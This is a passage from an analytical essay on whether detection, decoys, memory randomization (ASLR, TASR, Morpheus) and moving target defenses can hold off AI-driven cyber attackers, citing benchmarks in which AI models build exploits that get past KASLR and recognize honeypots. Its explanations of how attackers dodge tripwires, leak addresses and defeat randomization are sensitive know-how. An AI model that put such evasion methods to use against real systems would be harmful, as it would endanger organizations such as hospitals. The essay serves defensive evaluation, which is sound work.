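
Sophos's argument requires only that the defense give the defender a chance to notice the intruder, even if it stops no one. The best-known version of this idea comes from Richard Bejtlich, who writes about security monitoring. *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) uses "defender's dilemma" for the common view in security that an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise an organization. Bejtlich set against this an "intruder's dilemma", in which the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start responding. The chance that somebody notices goes up as an intrusion spreads to more systems.

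Let q be the probability that one step of an intrusion touches a tripwire, meaning a decoy or anything else that raises an alarm on contact. If the steps are independent, an intrusion of n steps stays undetected with probability (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.05 and n = 50, that is 0.95^50, or about 7.7%. An intruder with a 95% chance of avoiding the tripwires at each step would therefore be detected in about 92% of 50-step intrusions.

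| Chance of touching a tripwire per step | Unseen after 10 steps | Unseen after 50 steps | Unseen after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.02 | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 0.005 | 95% | 78% | 61% |

An attacker that learns to cut q, its chance of touching a tripwire at each step, from 0.05 to 0.005 raises its chance of finishing 50 steps unseen from 7.7% to 78%. When q is small, the chance of finishing unseen depends almost entirely on qn, the average number of tripwires the attacker would touch over all n steps. Halving the number of steps therefore helps an attacker about as much as halving q.

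Real intrusions can take dozens of steps. Borah (2026), in *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, notes that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated intrusion built by AISI. At q = 0.05, an intruder would get through 32 steps unseen 19% of the time. But the simulation had no active defenders or detection tools, so the model's success doesn't show whether it could have avoided them. Borah works for Akto, a security vendor, but this limitation favors defenders and doesn't depend on anyone's product.

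The value of q depends on how well the attacker recognizes decoys. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, found that AI attackers recognized far more honeypots after being taught what signs to look for. If an attacker spots and avoids nine decoys in ten, q falls by a factor of ten. The defender can restore q by planting ten times as many decoys, but only if the new ones lack the sign that gave the old ones away. *PHANTOM* (2026), which proposes a way to tailor honeytokens to the organization that plants them, says that a skilled attacker will recognize a fake cloud credential made from a generic template.

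Where decoys are placed also matters. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) put a small language model in front of a mock database that leaked a real access key, with decoys beside it. The model read the key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy. Each of the two setups was run only once, so the result doesn't give a rate, but it does show that q can be zero along the attacker's path even on a system with plenty of decoys.

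### Alarms that fail together or come too late

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is right only if the steps are roughly independent. Suppose half of all attackers have q = 0.05 and the other half recognize every decoy and never touch one. Using the average q of 0.025, the formula gives 28% of 50-step intrusions staying unseen. The true figure is 54%, because an attacker who can recognize one of these decoys can recognize them all. A fault on the defender's side can also make the steps dependent. If every alarm goes to a mailbox that nobody reads, the intrusion stays unseen however many tripwires the intruder touches.

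Somebody also has to respond before the damage is done. Suppose the 50 steps take three hours, about how long Storm-0940, the group behind the ConnectWise attacks, needed in its faster cases to gain privileged access. Suppose also that the hospital takes an hour to cut off an intruder after an alarm. The intruder gets through about 17 steps in that hour, so only an alarm in the first 33 steps comes early enough. The intruder's chance of finishing rises from 7.7% to 0.95^33, or 18%. If the attacker then becomes ten times faster but no stealthier, and the hospital still takes an hour to respond, the whole intrusion takes 18 minutes and every alarm comes too late.

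This weakens an older argument for relying on detection. *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), a post on Bejtlich's TaoSecurity blog, responds to the claim that the best intruders are undetectable. It argues that intruders generally can't hide perfectly and forever, and that although those who stay briefly and steal little are harder to detect, a short stay and a small theft are both good for the defender. That is reassuring as long as a short stay means a small theft, but an AI attacker that can find and copy the patient database in an afternoon is harder to detect without having to steal less.

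Retellings can also easily omit the condition that the defender must respond. Bejtlich wrote that one detection lets the defender "initiate incident response". ExtraHop, which sells network detection, credits Bejtlich with the idea but says that one detection is enough "to prevent real damage", which is true only if the response works and comes in time. Dark Reading's *The Detection Trap*, an opinion piece from before the current AI attackers, describes breaches in which detection worked but overworked security teams missed the alerts.

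The obvious answer is to automate the response. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an intruder logged in to a honeypot and then sent a request to the real database. The system refused the request within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, even though the intruder held a valid key. All 100 of a legitimate user's requests went through. At that speed, a system has time to act on an alarm even if the intrusion takes only 18 minutes.

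Deciding what to do is harder when there is no single clear signal. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) had language models read network activity and order blocks during a simulated attack. The models contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials. Four of the five failures came from reports that did not fit the required format, and in the other the model decided to do nothing. If a defender like that acted on the hospital's tripwires and succeeded at the same rate, the intruder's chance of getting through 50 steps would be about 33% instead of 7.7%, even with no delay. That success rate can probably be improved, though, because format errors should be among the easier faults to fix.

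Automatic responses can also block legitimate users who happen to use a honeytoken. In one of Ghifiardi's exercises, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key found a planted one, used it instead and lost its access. This kind of false alarm could become common as more organizations give AI agents routine work. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are narrow and easy to undo, such as blocking one client for 15 minutes. AI may also make false alarms less work to check, which would let defenders set more sensitive alert thresholds, according to *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026).

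### What the advocates of deception promise

Many of the people who say that delay and detection are enough also sell the tools. Sant-Miller wrote *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries* for Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells a deception product called Guile ("SI" is the firm's term for AI). When Booz Allen gave AI attackers two hours in a controlled environment, its strongest setup, which combined decoys with automatic containment, cut their success by more than 95% compared with no deception. In live-scenario tests, containment began within seconds of an attacker engaging a trap. The article doesn't give the number of trials. It also doesn't compare the setup with containment triggered by ordinary alarms, so it is hard to tell how much the decoys contributed. The article claims only that the product "buys defenders time now" while they improve their other defenses, which is fairly modest.

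*Hacking the Hackers* (Horizon3.ai, 2026) found no statistically significant evidence that decoys drew AI attackers away from real weaknesses, since an agent working in parallel can attack both the decoy and the real target. Horizon3.ai, which also has a commercial interest in deception, drops that half of the traditional case for decoys. It advises defenders to use them to catch attackers and to assume that the real target is still under attack. This case for decoys is narrower than Booz Allen's, and it makes a fast response essential.

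ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* describes deception trials that the NCSC, which has no product to sell, ran with 121 organizations and 14 commercial providers. The agency concluded that deception can slow attackers and make them easier to detect, but is "not a magic fix". Badly configured tools can miss intruders, give defenders a false sense of security or create new openings. The agency also found a lack of outcome-based measurements, so the trials are better evidence that organizations see value in deception than that it prevents harm.

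Only 10% of organizations in the trials publicly disclosed that they used decoys. The agency thinks the rest may be missing an opportunity, because some research suggests that attackers are less confident when they believe deception is in use. But an announcement also forewarns attackers. Although it might make a human intruder hesitate, the operator of an AI attacker could respond by adding a list of honeypot signs to the AI's instructions.

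Ghifiardi's main experiment is a useful check on all of these claims because it separated decoys from ordinary repairs. With the leaked key in place, a small model stole the records in all 20 sessions. Removing the key cut that to 0 out of 20, and so did replacing it with a fake one that raised an alarm, so the decoy prevented no more thefts than the repair alone. The decoy did let the system identify the attacker and cut it off in 19 of those 20 sessions. The model had only 4 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to much stronger attackers.

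A skeptic could take this as a reason to spend the money on repairs, which is good advice for known flaws. But the hospital can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, and a fake password can still catch an intruder who got in through one. In the guard example, a tripwire on the road home from the sites can catch a thief who has been to C, even if the guard doesn't know C exists. I think this is the best answer to the unmodeled-move argument, though it fails if the thief also knows a road without tripwires.

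### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact:

- Does probing defeat randomization? Skeptics expect a capable attacker to find a leak or a way to test guesses, after which the size of the secret no longer matters.
- Can AI attackers see through decoys? Those who rely on detection need q to stay well above zero against attackers who know the signs and have an incentive to avoid them.
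- Whose costs grow faster? Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* argues from a conceptual model that attackers face a bounded search while defenders face a problem that grows combinatorially. Supporters of long keys and cheap decoys think a defender can add work for the attacker faster than it adds work for itself.
- How long does any advantage last? A delay of three hours may be plenty for a defender that responds in a second and worthless to one that reads its alerts the next morning. Attackers can also learn the signs of a decoy or find a leak once and then reuse that knowledge against everyone with the same defense.

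## Whether randomized memory stops an attacker who can probe

Address space layout randomization (ASLR), the most widely deployed moving target defense, runs on nearly every modern phone, laptop and server, and attackers have tried to get past it for more than twenty years. It is therefore a good test of the skeptics' prediction that probing defeats randomization.

### What the randomization hides

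A running program's code and data are stored in memory at numerical addresses. Many attacks start with a flaw that lets the attacker overwrite an address the program is about to use, such as the one where it will continue after finishing its current task. The attacker can then choose what the program does next. The W^X rule generally stops attackers from running code they have written into memory, so they send the program to useful code it already contains, often in the standard library that almost every program loads. To do that, they need to know the code's address.

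Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues (2014) explain in *On the Challenges of Effective Movement* that attackers used to be able to find memory addresses easily by studying their own copy of a program, because the addresses were the same on every machine running that version. ASLR shifts the main regions of memory by random amounts each time the program starts. An address copied from another machine then points to the wrong place, and using it usually crashes the program.

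In 2014, 64-bit Linux randomly picked one of 2^28 positions for a program's libraries, one of 2^22 for its stack and one of 2^13 for its heap. The stack and heap hold the program's working data. But the libraries moved as a single block, so an attacker who located one could calculate where the others were. Many programs also kept their main code at a fixed address because their developers had not turned on the option to randomize it. And the layout stays the same until the program restarts, and a server program can run for months without restarting.

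### Six ways past a secret layout

In the model by Evans and colleagues, the random layout is the secret key, and re-randomizing it before an exploit finishes wastes the attacker's work. How much this helps depends on what information the attack requires.

| Attack | How it gets past the secret | Does redrawing the key help? |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Exploits something the defender did not randomize | No |
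| Deputy | Tricks the program into applying its own key to the attacker's input | No |
| Brute force | Tries keys until one works | At most doubles the expected time |
| Entropy reduction | Uses an exploit that works for many keys at once, so it needs fewer guesses | At most doubles the expected time |
| Probing | Makes the program reveal the key, then uses it | Only if the redraw comes between the leak and its use |
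| Incremental | Learns the key one piece at a time | Yes, if redraws are frequent enough |

An attacker can circumvent ASLR without knowing any memory addresses. Suppose a flaw in the hospital's database lets an attacker write past the end of one field in a record and into the next. ASLR may put the record anywhere in memory, but the second field still comes right after the first, so the attacker can corrupt it.

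Evans and colleagues compare a partial overwrite to a deputy attack. The attacker changes only the last part of an address already in memory and leaves the random part alone. The altered address points to a different spot in the same block of code, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the block is.

Entropy reduction lowers the number of random bits an attacker must guess. If an exploit works wherever it lands within a 128-byte stretch of memory, that number falls by up to seven. A malicious script on a web page can fill much of the browser's memory with copies of the attacker's code, and Evans and colleagues report that a well-built attack of this kind often succeeds on the first try.

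An attacker who is better at finding flaws will find more of the ones that don't depend on the memory layout, and re-randomizing the layout doesn't protect against those, however often it is done.

### Why moving the target adds only one bit

Repeatedly re-randomizing memory makes a target at most twice as hard to find as randomizing it once, if the attacker is simply guessing.

If the defender picks one of M = 2^N possible keys at random and never changes it, the attacker can cross off each wrong guess and will find the key after (M + 1)/2 guesses on average, or about 2^(N−1). If the defender instead redraws the key after every guess, crossing off keys doesn't help, because the new key may be one the attacker has already tried. Each guess then succeeds with probability 1/M, so the average rises to M, or 2^N, which is equivalent to adding one bit to the key. Redrawing more often than that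 adds no security, since the attacker learns nothing between guesses.

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested this kind of guessing on the Apache web server, running on 32-bit Linux with the PaX version of ASLR. They added a known type of flaw to the server and attacked it over the network. Earlier attacks of this type would have had to find both the stack and the library, which together had 40 bits of randomness. Their attack didn't need the stack's position, so they had to guess only the library's 16 bits.

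A wrong guess crashed the process handling the connection, while a right one produced a visibly different response. Apache replaced each crashed process with one that had the same layout, so the attackers could rule out each wrong guess. With N = 16, they needed 32,768 guesses on average and 65,536 at worst. The attack took 216 seconds on average, at about 150 guesses a second. If Apache had drawn a new layout after every crash, the average would have risen to 65,536 guesses, which would have taken a little over seven minutes.

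Redrawing the key after each guess removes the upper limit on how long the attack can take. After 65,536 guesses, an attacker is certain to have found a fixed key but has a 37% chance of having missed a redrawn one. This makes little difference if the attacker can keep guessing.

A longer key helps far more than constant redrawing, which only doubles the average time an attack takes. If the attack had needed to guess 28 bits, the figure for libraries on 64-bit Linux, the twelve extra bits would have made it take 4,096 times as long, or just over ten days on average at the same rate of guessing. Shacham and colleagues therefore suggested moving to 64-bit machines as the most promising fix.

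On a security mailing list, a poster named Brad objected that the 216 seconds depended on unrealistically good conditions, including a server set to allow 150 simultaneous connections. That is a fair criticism of the 216-second figure, but the factor of two doesn't depend on how fast the attacker guesses.

An attack that causes tens of thousands of crashes should be easy to notice, which favors defenders who rely on detection. Shacham and colleagues agreed that defenders can detect such an attack but thought a good response was hard to design. Taking the server offline causes some of the harm the attacker intended, and leaving it running while someone looks for the flaw gives the attacker time to finish. The attack took only 216 seconds, so a person probably couldn't respond in time.

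### When the secret comes in pieces

Moving helps much more when the attacker has to learn the key one piece at a time. Evans and colleagues take a four-byte key as an example. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the whole key has 2^32, or about four billion. But if the attacker can tell when it has the first byte right, it can keep that byte and go on to the second. Finding the whole key this way takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes, and 514 on average.

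If the defender changes the key before the attacker has found all four bytes, the attacker has to start again. The last column of the table below uses the Apache attack's rate of 150 probes a second.

| Key changes after | Chance of breaking any one key | Average probes needed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Certain within 1,024 probes | 514 | 3 seconds |
| 100 probes | 1 in 1,100 | 110,000 | 12 minutes |
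| 50 probes | 1 in 19,000 | 930,000 | 1.7 hours |
| 25 probes | 1 in 340,000 | 8.5 million | 16 hours |
| 4 probes | 1 in 4.3 billion | 17 billion | 3.6 years |

If the server changes its key after every four probes, the attacker has to guess each byte correctly on the first try, which restores the key's full 32-bit strength. If it waits for 100 probes, Evans and colleagues consider the defense ineffective. But a probe looks like an ordinary network message, so the server would have to change its key after every four messages, which a busy server can't easily do.

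Defenders therefore often change the key at fixed time intervals, which makes the attacker's speed much more important. Evans and colleagues cite a system that changed this kind of key every 100 milliseconds and slowed programs by 14% on average. An attacker sending 150 probes a second gets 15 tries at each key and needs about three and a half days on average to succeed. One that sends 1,500 a second gets 150 tries at each key and needs about 21 seconds. A tenfold gain in speed cuts the time nearly 15,000-fold because the attacker has to complete four separate searches before the key changes. An interval that is comfortably safe against today's attackers could therefore lose nearly all of its protective value against a somewhat faster attacker.

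A defender can also stop the attacker from confirming the pieces separately. Evans and colleagues describe combining 24 bits of ASLR entropy with a scrambled instruction set that the attacker could otherwise work out one byte at a time. If either guess is wrong, the server crashes in the same way, so the attacker can't tell whether the other guess was right and has to guess all 24 + 8 = 32 bits at once. This doesn't help against an attack that reuses the program's own code, because such an attack doesn't have to guess the scrambling.

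A more radical design needs no secret. The defender runs two copies of the program, with no address valid in both, and sends every input to both. An attack that relies on a particular address can work in at most one copy, and the system raises an alarm when the two behave differently. Guessing faster or learning both layouts doesn't help the attacker, though an attack that needs no address still works. The defender also has to do the work twice and keep the copies closely synchronized, which is hard for programs that do many things at once.

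### One leaked address

Attackers rarely need thousands of guesses if they can get the program to reveal an address. A common flaw makes a program send back more of its memory than it should, and the extra data may include the address of a piece of code. Because ASLR moves whole regions together, an attacker who learns that one address can work out where everything else in the region is.

An attacker may not need a flaw of that sort. In *Moving Target Techniques*, Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer (2016) describe how an attacker can learn the contents of memory from how long a server takes to answer. They examined a diversified version of the main Linux system library and found that, for 45% of its functions, a single timing measurement narrowed the possibilities to ten or fewer.

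Defenders tried finer-grained randomization, shuffling individual functions or smaller pieces of code. *Moving Targets vs. Moving Adversaries* (Sadeghi, 2017) reports that researchers then showed that an attacker with a single leaked code address could defeat any such scheme. Defenders next tried to stop attackers from reading the code at all, which also proved difficult. Sadeghi expected the arms race to continue.

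The alternative is to move the program after the leak but before the attacker can use it. Evans and colleagues pointed out that this leaves very little time. Even in 2011, attackers could build the final exploit automatically from the leaked address, so the defender had only about two network round trips to move the program. An AI attacker that writes exploits faster therefore gains little at this stage, but it can find leaks that nobody knew about.

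Bigelow, Hobson and colleagues noted in *Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures* (2015) that an earlier system could move a program's memory once a second, but a remote attacker could leak an address and use it well within that time. Their own system, TASR, moves the program's code after it produces output and before it accepts the next input, instead of on a timer. A remote attacker learns about the layout from the program's output and has to send input to exploit it, so the code has moved by the time the attacker can use a leaked address.

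This protection doesn't weaken as the attacker gets faster, because the program won't read any reply, however fast, until the move is finished. On a standard set of test programs, TASR slowed execution by only 2.1% on average and 10.1% at worst.

TASR doesn't stop partial overwrites, though, or attacks that change data without redirecting the program. It can't protect a browser's script engine, where the attacker's own script can read an address and use it without the program sending any output. It also relies on a trustworthy operating system, so it doesn't protect against flaws in the kernel, the core of that system. The prototype worked only on C programs, which users had to recompile from source code.

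### The chip that nobody broke

The best-known success for continual re-randomization is Morpheus, a processor design from the University of Michigan. It encrypts details that attackers need but ordinary programmers never use, such as the location and format of program code, and re-randomizes them while the machine runs. According to the university's *DARPA pitted 500+ hackers against this computer chip. The chip won* (2021), it does this about 20 times a second, and much faster when it detects what looks like an attack.

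In 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered security researchers cash rewards for breaking into Morpheus and six other secure processors. Those who attacked Morpheus tried to break into a mock medical database over the internet. Nobody succeeded in the three-month contest, even though Morpheus was the second most popular target.

Morpheus's clean record in this contest is fairly weak evidence that it was better than the other processors, though accounts of the result can make it sound stronger. DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports more than 580 researchers and more than 13,000 hours of work, but those totals cover every design in the contest. The researchers found ten valid vulnerabilities, seven of them critical. If ten vulnerabilities fell at random among seven processors, any given processor would have about a 21% chance of having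 none. The chance should be somewhat lower for Morpheus, which drew more attention than most.

The contest also didn't show how much the redrawing contributed. Measuring that would have required testing the same attackers against a version of Morpheus that drew its random values once and kept them. At 20 redraws a second, each value lasts 50 milliseconds, and an attacker on a nearby machine can make many round trips in that time. Morpheus therefore depends partly on recognizing attacks and redrawing faster in response. Evans and colleagues had warned that a sophisticated attacker may find a probe that doesn't set off this kind of trigger.

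The attackers in the contest were human researchers in 2020, so the results can't support Todd Austin's claim that Morpheus is "perhaps the closest thing to a future-proof secure system". Austin led the team and co-founded a company to develop the technology.

### What AI-written exploits got past

By 2026, AI models were defeating KASLR, the kernel's version of ASLR, by combining a flaw that let them write to memory with one that revealed an address. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview built a working Linux exploit by chaining two to four flaws. The model also found a place where the kernel deliberately gives an address to ordinary programs, so it could learn that address without exploiting a memory error.

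KASLR thus makes the attacker find two flaws instead of one. Suppose a human attacker with a write flaw finds a usable leak one time in ten. KASLR then stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. If an AI attacker finds a leak nine times in ten, KASLR stops only 10%.

Leaving out KASLR can still make an attack easier. FreeBSD does not randomize where its kernel loads, and Carlini and colleagues note that Mythos Preview's attack on its file-sharing service therefore needed no leak to locate the kernel's code. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, rated one AI-found flaw as low severity for its own products, partly because their default protections include KASLR.

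The best measurements come from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues collected 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 (the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser) and in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, they gave each AI agent an input that triggered it and two hours to build a working exploit with the standard defenses off. They then turned the defenses on and reran the tasks the agent had solved.

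| Model | Solved with defenses off | Still solved with defenses on | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |

Three other models solved between 4 and 12 tasks with the defenses off and none with them on. The defenses stopped most exploits, even from the best model, but they stopped a smaller share as the models got better. This is roughly what the skeptics predict. The table compares models from the spring of 2026. Much stronger models have been released since, and a larger share of their exploits would probably work despite the defenses.

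These figures don't isolate the effect of randomization. For ordinary programs, Wang and colleagues switched on ASLR together with a check for overwritten memory, and for V8 they added a sandbox. In the kernel tests, they also restricted access to some features that attackers often use. Each agent had only one attempt at each task, so some of the drop may be bad luck on the second run. One V8 flaw shows ASLR's contribution more clearly. GPT-5.4's exploit for it failed once the defenses were back on, partly because the agent could no longer work out the addresses it needed.

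The benchmark also didn't test re-randomizing memory during an attack, but it provides some evidence about re-randomizing between attempts. Linux chooses the kernel's position when it boots, and the kernel tests started a new virtual machine for each connection, so the layout should have been different every time. Agents still solved 12 kernel tasks with the defenses on. In ExploitBench, a separate benchmark, graders replayed parts of each exploit under several random memory layouts, so that a hard-coded address would fail. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview still reached full code execution on 21 of 41 flaws. Its exploits could apparently handle a new layout on each run, which someone attacking many hospitals would need.

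The methods Wang and colleagues describe fit Evans and colleagues' classes fairly well. Some agents overwrote part of an address, which TASR would not have stopped. Others guessed a few remaining bits, and redrawing adds at most one more bit to guess. Against the kernel, some altered data instead of redirecting code, and others used timing-style leaks. Redrawing at the right moment might have helped against the leaks, but Wang and colleagues don't give counts for each method, so it is hard to tell how many of the surviving exploits it would have stopped.

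### A test that would settle it

The missing experiment would give the same model the same budget against several versions of one target that differ only in when they randomize the memory layout. One version would never randomize it, another would choose a layout once at startup, a third would choose a new one every second, and a fourth would choose a new one after every output, as TASR does. ExploitGym would be a good starting point because its defenses can be switched on and off separately.

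The attacker should know everything about how each version works, including the redraw schedule, except the random values. Otherwise the test might measure the effect of surprise, which wears off. Each task also needs several runs that record probes and crashes as well as the final result, because an attack that succeeds after 30,000 crashes is much easier to catch than one that succeeds after two. The sample has to be fairly large. Mythos Preview solved 25 of its 107 ordinary-program tasks with the defenses on, and if redrawing cut that to 12, the drop would probably not be due to chance. The 12 kernel tasks it had solved with the defenses off are too few to show much.

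Running the test on increasingly capable models would show whether the defense still works as attackers improve. If their success rate rose against the fixed layout but stayed flat against the one that changes after every output, then well-timed randomization would be stopping attackers that can beat ordinary randomization. If both rates rose together, the more capable models would mostly be succeeding with attacks that don't need the layout, and the hospital would do better to spend its money on removing flaws than on re-randomizing memory.

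## Whether shifting networks and rotating detectors help

Randomizing memory barely affects ordinary users, because they never need to know where a program's code is stored. Most other moving target defenses change things that users rely on, such as a server's address or operating system. Each change disrupts somebody's work, so the defender has to decide how often the added security justifies the disruption.

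### What moves and what breaks

The simplest method is address shuffling. *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms* (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a server that moves every 20 minutes to a random address of the form 192.122.X.Y. With 256 possible values each for X and Y, there are 65,536 addresses, or 16 bits of entropy. Each move makes earlier maps of the network wrong, but an attacker who can check 1,000 addresses a second needs at most 66 seconds to find the server again, which leaves almost 19 minutes to attack it. Moving the server also interrupts legitimate users, because TCP, the protocol that carries most web and database traffic, ties each connection to a fixed address. A radiologist halfway through uploading a scan, for example, has to start again.

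Defenders can also rotate the software itself. Ballot and colleagues describe one system that runs a website alternately on Apache and Nginx, two web server programs. An exploit written for one usually fails on the other, but a flaw in the website's own code remains because that code runs on both. Another system takes its operating system from a queue of clean copies, so an intruder who has taken over one copy loses it when that copy is retired. The system scans each retired copy for signs of tampering before using it again. If the hospital alternated between platforms, its two administrators would have to understand and patch both.

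Rotation can even help some attackers. Suppose an attacker has an exploit for Apache and none for Nginx. If the hospital always ran Nginx, the exploit would be useless, but if it rotates between the two, the attacker only has to wait until it runs Apache. Rotation therefore works best against an intruder who needs to stay for weeks, and poorly against one who can copy the patient database in ten minutes.

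Decoys need new addresses for a different reason, which is to stop attackers from keeping track of which machines are fake. *Effectiveness of IP Address Randomization in Decoy-Based Moving Target Defense*, by Clark, Sun and Poovendran, considers a network where one physical machine runs hundreds of simplified decoys. These tend to answer more slowly than a real server, so an attacker can time their replies and rule them out one by one. Changing every address makes the attacker's list useless. The real server has to change its address at the same moment, or the attacker could pick it out as the one that never moves, but the change breaks every outside connection to it.

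In Clark and colleagues' model, the attacker needs an average of 1/μ + k/λ to identify the real server. The first term is the average wait before the attacker happens to probe it. The second is the average time to receive the k replies the attacker needs to be confident, at 1/λ each. A faster attacker can shorten only the first term, but the second may already be very short. For example, 20 replies at a twentieth of a second each take one second. Clark and colleagues also assume a single attacker and a system that blocks any unknown address that sends probes too quickly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked from many short-lived machines, which could divide the probes among them so that each stayed under such a limit.

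### When to move

In their survey *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019) describe the basic trade-off in how often a system should shift. A system that shifts too rarely gives the attacker time to scan it and break in, while one that shifts too often wastes resources and degrades the service, even when nobody is attacking.

The pattern of the moves matters as well as their number. Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*, warn that an attacker with enough time will learn to predict any deterministic pattern. FlipIt, a game that Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels, Alina Oprea and Ronald Rivest published in 2013, shows how this applies to timing. Two players compete for one resource, such as an administrator's password. Either can seize it at any moment, but each move deducts a fixed amount from that player's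 score, and neither can see who holds the resource without moving.

If the hospital resets the password every midnight, an attacker who steals it at 12:01 holds it for almost the whole day with one theft. If the resets instead come at random, with the same chance in every minute and an average of one a day, an attacker who steals the password once a day holds it only 63% of the time. To hold it 95% of the time, the attacker has to steal it about ten times a day. Random timing therefore raises the attacker's costs, but this matters less if each theft costs an AI attacker a few cents.

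Li and Zheng (2019), in *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense*, make the opposite assumption about what the attacker sees. Their attacker notices every move immediately, guesses the new configuration and starts working on it, but needs time to break in. The defender announces its strategy in advance, as in the Stackelberg games used for airport patrols, and tries to minimize this quantity:

cost per hour = (expected hours under the attacker's control + cost of one move) / hours between moves

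Random timing doesn't help against an attacker who can see when the defender moves. A fixed interval is at least as good as random ones with the same average, because the extra time the attacker gets inside during a long gap may not be offset by a short one. A hospital should therefore move at random times if it can hide its moves. Otherwise it may as well keep to a schedule, as long as the attacker can't predict the new configuration.

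Suppose the attacker always guesses the configuration correctly and needs exactly ten hours to break in, and the hospital considers the disruption from one move as bad as half an hour with an intruder in control. The best plan is to move every ten hours, just before the attacker succeeds. Now suppose the attacker becomes ten times faster.

| Time the attack takes | Time between moves | Cost per day, in hours of intruder control |
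|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10 hours | 1.2 |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 22.8 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 12 |
| 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 120 |
| 6 minutes | Never moves | 24 |

Keeping the old schedule would be nearly as bad as having no defense. Moving every hour instead keeps the attacker out but causes ten times as much disruption as before. If the attacker becomes ten times faster again, keeping it out would do five times as much harm as letting it in. In this example, moving is worthwhile only while one move does less harm than an intruder would do in the time an attack takes. A defender facing faster attackers therefore needs to make each move less disruptive as well as move more often.

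Real attacks don't all take the same time. Li and Zheng's simulations draw attack times from an exponential distribution, in which many attacks finish well before the average. With an average of ten hours and the same cost per move, the best interval between moves is about 3.6 hours, and the daily cost is 7.2. If the average falls to one hour, the best interval falls only to about 1.7 hours, but the daily cost rises to 19.5. The defender loses more in both cases because some attacks succeed quickly whatever the schedule.

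The model also assumes that the defender knows how long attacks usually take, which is hard to know when attackers are improving quickly. The table shows how much an outdated estimate can hurt the defender.

### Thin evidence and little adoption

Most of the evidence comes from models like these. Cho and colleagues found that researchers had mostly evaluated moving target defenses with mathematical models or simulations, and rarely on real test networks. Most of the simulated attackers were outsiders still scanning for a way in, so the results are weak evidence of how well these defenses work against an intruder who already controls a machine inside the network. Researchers had also paid much less attention to the quality of service for users than to security, although defenders give up some of that quality to use these defenses.

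Even a favorable simulation result can depend heavily on the details. *A Receding-Horizon MDP Approach for Performance Evaluation of Moving Target Defense* (Qian, Fu and Zhu, 2020) simulated a network of 20 machines in which intrusion detectors moved at random among ten of them. Before each step, the attacker could see where the detectors were but not where they would be next. It lost if it attacked a machine just as a detector arrived there.

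Moving the detectors frequently reduced the attacker's success rate. But moving them every five steps was worse than never moving them, because a fixed detector sometimes blocked the attacker's path and moving it cleared the way. Qian and colleagues caution that this result could change with different starting positions. When the attacker started fewer than three steps from its target, moving the detectors made almost no difference. An attacker who knew the detectors' whole sequence of moves in advance always reached the target, which is a good reason to produce the sequence with a cryptographic generator.

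None of these studies used an AI attacker. The models can represent one by shortening the attack time or raising the scanning rate, but these changes don't capture differences in how it attacks. For example, an agent might ignore the shuffled addresses and read the server's current address from a configuration file.

Few organizations have adopted these defenses. In *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection* (2016), researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, wrote that only a handful of moving target defenses, most notably ASLR, were widely used after more than ten years of research. They suspected that most of the others break things that users and administrators depend on, so the added security isn't worth the disruption.

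To test the idea, they graphed everything a user and an attacker each need to succeed and rated the difficulty of each step. By their estimate, ASLR raised the attacker's effort by roughly a quarter and the user's by 0.25%. These figures come from the researchers' own ratings, not from measurements of real attacks. Still, I find the explanation convincing. Only attackers need to know a memory address in advance, while legitimate users also need to know a server's network address. Experts in an earlier survey, described by Cho and colleagues, rated ASLR and instruction scrambling best on cost and effectiveness, and network randomization worst.

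Adoption may also be low for a simpler reason. Qian and colleagues point out that the security a dynamic defense adds is hard to measure, which makes deploying one hard to justify. There is some adoption, since Ballot and colleagues report that some companies sell moving target defenses.

### Detectors that change at random

Defenders can also randomize their malware detectors. Many detectors are machine learning models, which attackers can often fool by making small changes to a file that leave its behavior intact. If the detector keeps changing, the attacker can't be sure which version will scan the file.

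Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomizing a defense can backfire when attackers can try again. Suppose a randomized detector has a 90% chance of catching a particular malicious file on each submission. If the attacker submits the file ten times, the chance that the detector catches it every time is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A detector that makes its random choices once and keeps them also has a 90% chance of catching the file on the first try. But if it catches the file once, it will catch it every time, so resubmitting the file doesn't help the attacker. The rotating web server has the same weakness as the first detector, since a patient attacker eventually gets the version it wants.

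One experiment tested randomness in image classifiers, using a defense that adds random noise to 100 copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. When the attacker could resubmit the same image, the defense did worse than a version that used the same noise every time, and the gap grew with the number of attempts.

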